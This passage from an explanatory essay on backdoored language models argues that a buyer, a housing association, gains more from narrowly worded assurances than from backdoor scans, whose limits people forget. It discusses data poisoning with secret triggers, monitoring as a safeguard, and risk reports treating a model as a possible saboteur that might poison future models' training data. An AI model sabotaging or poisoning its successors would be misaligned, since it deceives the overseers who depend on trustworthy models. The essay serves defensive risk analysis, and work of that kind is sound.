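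- The model probably couldn't hide such goals from its testers. Part of the evidence is that models which researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave often admitted it when pressed. A backdoored model doesn't need to be a good liar, since it is the attacker who keeps the trigger secret.

According to NDTV (2026), Anthropic expected narrow bad behaviours, such as backdoors from deliberate data poisoning, to be "especially difficult to catch". It relies on monitoring and other safeguards for the remaining risk, as the housing association relies on its six folders. This is probably the right structure, although a coding agent that works for hours at a time is far harder to limit than a mail sorter.

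METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if there had not already been weeks of public deployment without a major incident. That record is almost no evidence against a backdoor activated by a secret trigger phrase.

Anthropic's reports do cover an unusual attacker position, the AI model itself. Anthropic (2025), a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, treated the model as a possible saboteur, and one pathway it considered was that the model might poison the training data of future models. METR (2025) agreed with the report that the overall risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. A later Anthropic risk report keeps this pathway, as *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Claude now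 writes a large majority of the code that enters Anthropic's production systems, which gives it some of an insider's access. A buyer listing everyone who could have planted a backdoor in a new model would have to include the previous model.

### Is a limited claim worth making?

Limited claims help a buyer decide whether to use a model that nobody can prove is clean. Checking that the hash matches takes little effort and rules out a malicious re-uploader. A contractor's written statement about the fine-tuning gives the association something to enforce if the statement is false, especially if the contract includes audit rights. Working out the wording also exposes gaps. The association might never have noticed that strangers wrote its training data if nobody had listed the possible attackers.

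The objection is that people forget the limits. "Scanner S found no phrase trigger" becomes "scanned" on a slide and "safe" in a meeting. The joint guide describes a case of ordinary malware in which people kept uploading malicious model files to popular sharing platforms and security checks didn't flag them. A user who took the lack of a warning to mean a file was safe would have been wrong. Reese and colleagues suggest certification by an official body as one way to get models tested, but a certificate could mislead even more people. They warn that defenders can't be certain a model is completely clean even after treating it to remove a backdoor, but a buyer who sees the certificate may never read that warning.

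False assurance causes harm by changing what people do. Suppose a clean scan lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1% to 0.56%, as it does when half of the plausible attacks are unlike the scanner's benchmark. The association therefore lets the model reply to tenants, which raises the worst loss from a backdoor from £5,000 to £500,000. If an attacker with a backdoor always causes the worst loss, the expected loss rises from £50 to £2,800, and the association would have been better off without the scan.

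This is a reason not to loosen the system because a scan found no backdoor, and to put the limits in the same statement as the claim. The association could write: "For the model file with this hash and this version of the sorting program, no backdoor can make us miss a legal deadline or pay a false invoice, as long as staff read every folder within two working days. This doesn't cover misfiled mail or any version that writes replies." The wording is clumsy, but it would be hard to mistake for a guarantee about the model.

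The objection is weaker against a claim like this than against a claim about a scan. The association can tell when its claim lapses, because that happens only if somebody changes the system or stops reading the folders. A scan loses its value when somebody invents a trigger the scanner misses, and the association may never hear about it.
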